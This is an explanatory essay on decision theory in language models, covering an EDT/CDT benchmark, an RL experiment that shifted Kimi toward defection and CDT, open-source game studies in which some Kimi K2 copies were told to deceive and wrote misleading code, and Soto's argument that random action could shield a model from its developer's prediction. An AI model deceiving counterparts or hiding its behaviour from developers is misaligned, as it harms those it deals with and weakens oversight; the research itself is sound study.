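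Once the letter arrives, paying would prove that you have no termites, so an updateful follower of EDT pays. But paying can't remove termites, so someone whose policy is to pay has them just as often as someone whose policy is to refuse, and also loses $1,000 whenever the house is sound. An updateless agent therefore refuses, as does a follower of CDT. In counterfactual mugging, only the updateless agent pays. A score that places models between EDT and CDT will therefore misrepresent an updateless model, because its choice agrees with CDT in the first problem and with neither theory in the second.

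Cooper examined the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not always give EDT's answer, leaving out 16 that also tested something else. EDT, its updateless version and FDT all agree on 13 of the remaining 17, so a preference for updateless choice can't explain those departures from EDT. Updateful and updateless EDT give different answers on only two of the 17, too few to show a tendency either way.

The benchmark's team tentatively plans to add questions that measure updatelessness separately. No published test seems to do this yet, using either counterfactual mugging or transparent Newcomb.

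### What models say and what they do

When a model is asked whether it would pay Omega $100, the payment is hypothetical, and the model has no money to lose. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* also warns that a model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones. In pilot runs, models were less willing to cooperate with a copy of themselves in a prisoner's dilemma than to take one box in Newcomb's problem, although the two problems have a similar structure.

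In the training experiment in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, choices had real consequences because the payoffs determined which behaviour the model learned. The researchers had Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, play prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 points and the cooperator lost 1. For each version of the game, the researchers collected 16 answers, scored each by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

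If eight of the 16 answers cooperate, each defector averages about 1.07 points and each cooperator about −0.07. Defectors lead by about 1.13 points however many answers cooperate, so training favours defection. Yet each answer would get 1 point if all 16 cooperated and nothing if all 16 defected.

After 70 steps of this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that CDT is the correct decision theory. On the benchmark's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. Training on choices therefore changed the model's stated views, even in abstract discussion. The researchers chose a simple set-up to make the effect easy to see, and *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* does not estimate how large it would be in ordinary training.

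The stated views also depended on how the researchers asked. Before training, none of Kimi's 20 answers agreed that cooperating with a twin is irrational, and after training 18 did. When the researchers asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, none of the answers was yes, before or after training. Most people on LessWrong recommend cooperating, so the trained model's answers to the two questions conflict.

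Updating makes no difference in a twin prisoner's dilemma, so the experiment concerns only the dispute between CDT and EDT. To test updating, an experimenter could play Omega with a language model almost exactly as Nesov described. If the coin landed tails, the experimenter would run a copy of the model that had been told "heads", see whether the copy paid, and reward the original accordingly, which is impossible with a person. The stakes would have to affect something the model was trying to do, for example by changing its limited budget for completing a task. Disguising the problem would also help, since a model that recognised it might just repeat an answer from its training data.

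### Games between readable programs

Programs that can read each other's code make commitments visible, and in theory this lets players sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can write and understand such programs.

They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and the names of the strategies. It was still right 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models had more trouble with strategies that involved chance.

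Copies of another model, Kimi K2, then wrote programs to play a game against each other. The researchers told some copies only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped. Each program could read the opposing program while it played. After ten rounds, the copies saw the results and each other's code, and wrote new programs for the next ten. A match consisted of ten of these ten-round stages, and each pairing played ten matches.

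All three types did best against the cooperative type, so cooperation had a disadvantage, but the other types exploited it only moderately. The deceptive type did not do much better than its opponents, even though it more often tried to exploit weaknesses in their code and sometimes wrote code designed to mislead them.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated what would happen if the types with higher payoffs became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population was stable if it consisted entirely of the cooperative type or entirely of the deceptive type. In the second game, players moved around a grid collecting coins and lost two points whenever their opponent took a coin of their colour. The type that simply maximised its payoff took over this game from any starting mixture.

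A program in these games is a short external commitment, because the model can't change it for ten rounds. The programs could read each other's code but made little use of this, and they examined it much less after the first stage. The models still responded to each other, since only about 10% of later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous one. They did so by rewriting their programs between stages and by writing programs that reacted to moves during play. In the prisoner's dilemma, they settled on simple programs that cooperated when the opponent did.

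Much of the cooperation may therefore have come from ordinary reciprocity, which doesn't require reading code. A single round of Chicken would test visible commitments better, because neither player could respond to the other's past behaviour and each would gain by committing first. The experiment also involved only two players at a time, and they always saw the code that would actually run, whereas companies negotiating through AI systems might not.

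### Whether training and competition favour updateless agents

Training or competition might make later models updateless, even if present ones are not. Soto has considered arguments for and against this. The argument against is that an updateless agent risks a lot on its early beliefs, while an agent that responds to what others do can avoid the worst conflicts. Soto compares this to betting, where cautious bettors outlast those who maximise their expected wealth.

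Suppose two bettors can repeatedly stake money at even odds on a coin they know lands their way 60% of the time. The first always stakes everything, which maximises expected wealth. After ten bets, the average result is about 6.2 times the starting sum, but the chance of having any money left is only 0.6%. The second follows the Kelly rule, which maximises long-run growth, and stakes 20% of the current total each time. After 100 bets, the second bettor typically has about 7.5 times the starting sum, while the first is almost certainly ruined.

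The comparison supports caution more than it supports updating. An updateful bettor who cares only about expected wealth would also stake everything each time, and an updateless bettor who cares enough about avoiding ruin could adopt the Kelly rule as a policy. Still, an agent that commits itself based on poor early beliefs can't correct them as it learns, so it may be especially prone to such losses.

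On the other side, Soto points out that others can exploit updateful agents, who might lose most of their resources. The game between two drivers shows how these pressures could balance if agents met at random to play it and whichever approach did better became more common. Committing to daring is the better choice only while fewer than one agent in 19 does it, so about 5% of the population would end up committed. The share of updateless agents could differ from this, because an updateless agent that expected many others to commit might adopt a policy of waiting.

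One of Soto's readers noted that such commitments help only if others can predict the agent better than chance, and that an agent can make itself harder to predict by acting partly at random. Competing agents might then gain by concealing how they will act. Copies of a language model are unusually easy to predict, at least for anyone who can run the same model, so acting at random may protect the model better against outsiders than against its developer.

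Soto also thinks that an AI system's decision theory may depend on the details of its training, because systems may extend the habits they learn there to new situations in different ways. The Kimi experiment supports this, since brief training on one kind of game changed the model's answers to general questions about decision theory. Soto considered it less than 50% likely that most superintelligent systems would converge on the same high degree of updatelessness and coordinate easily as a result.
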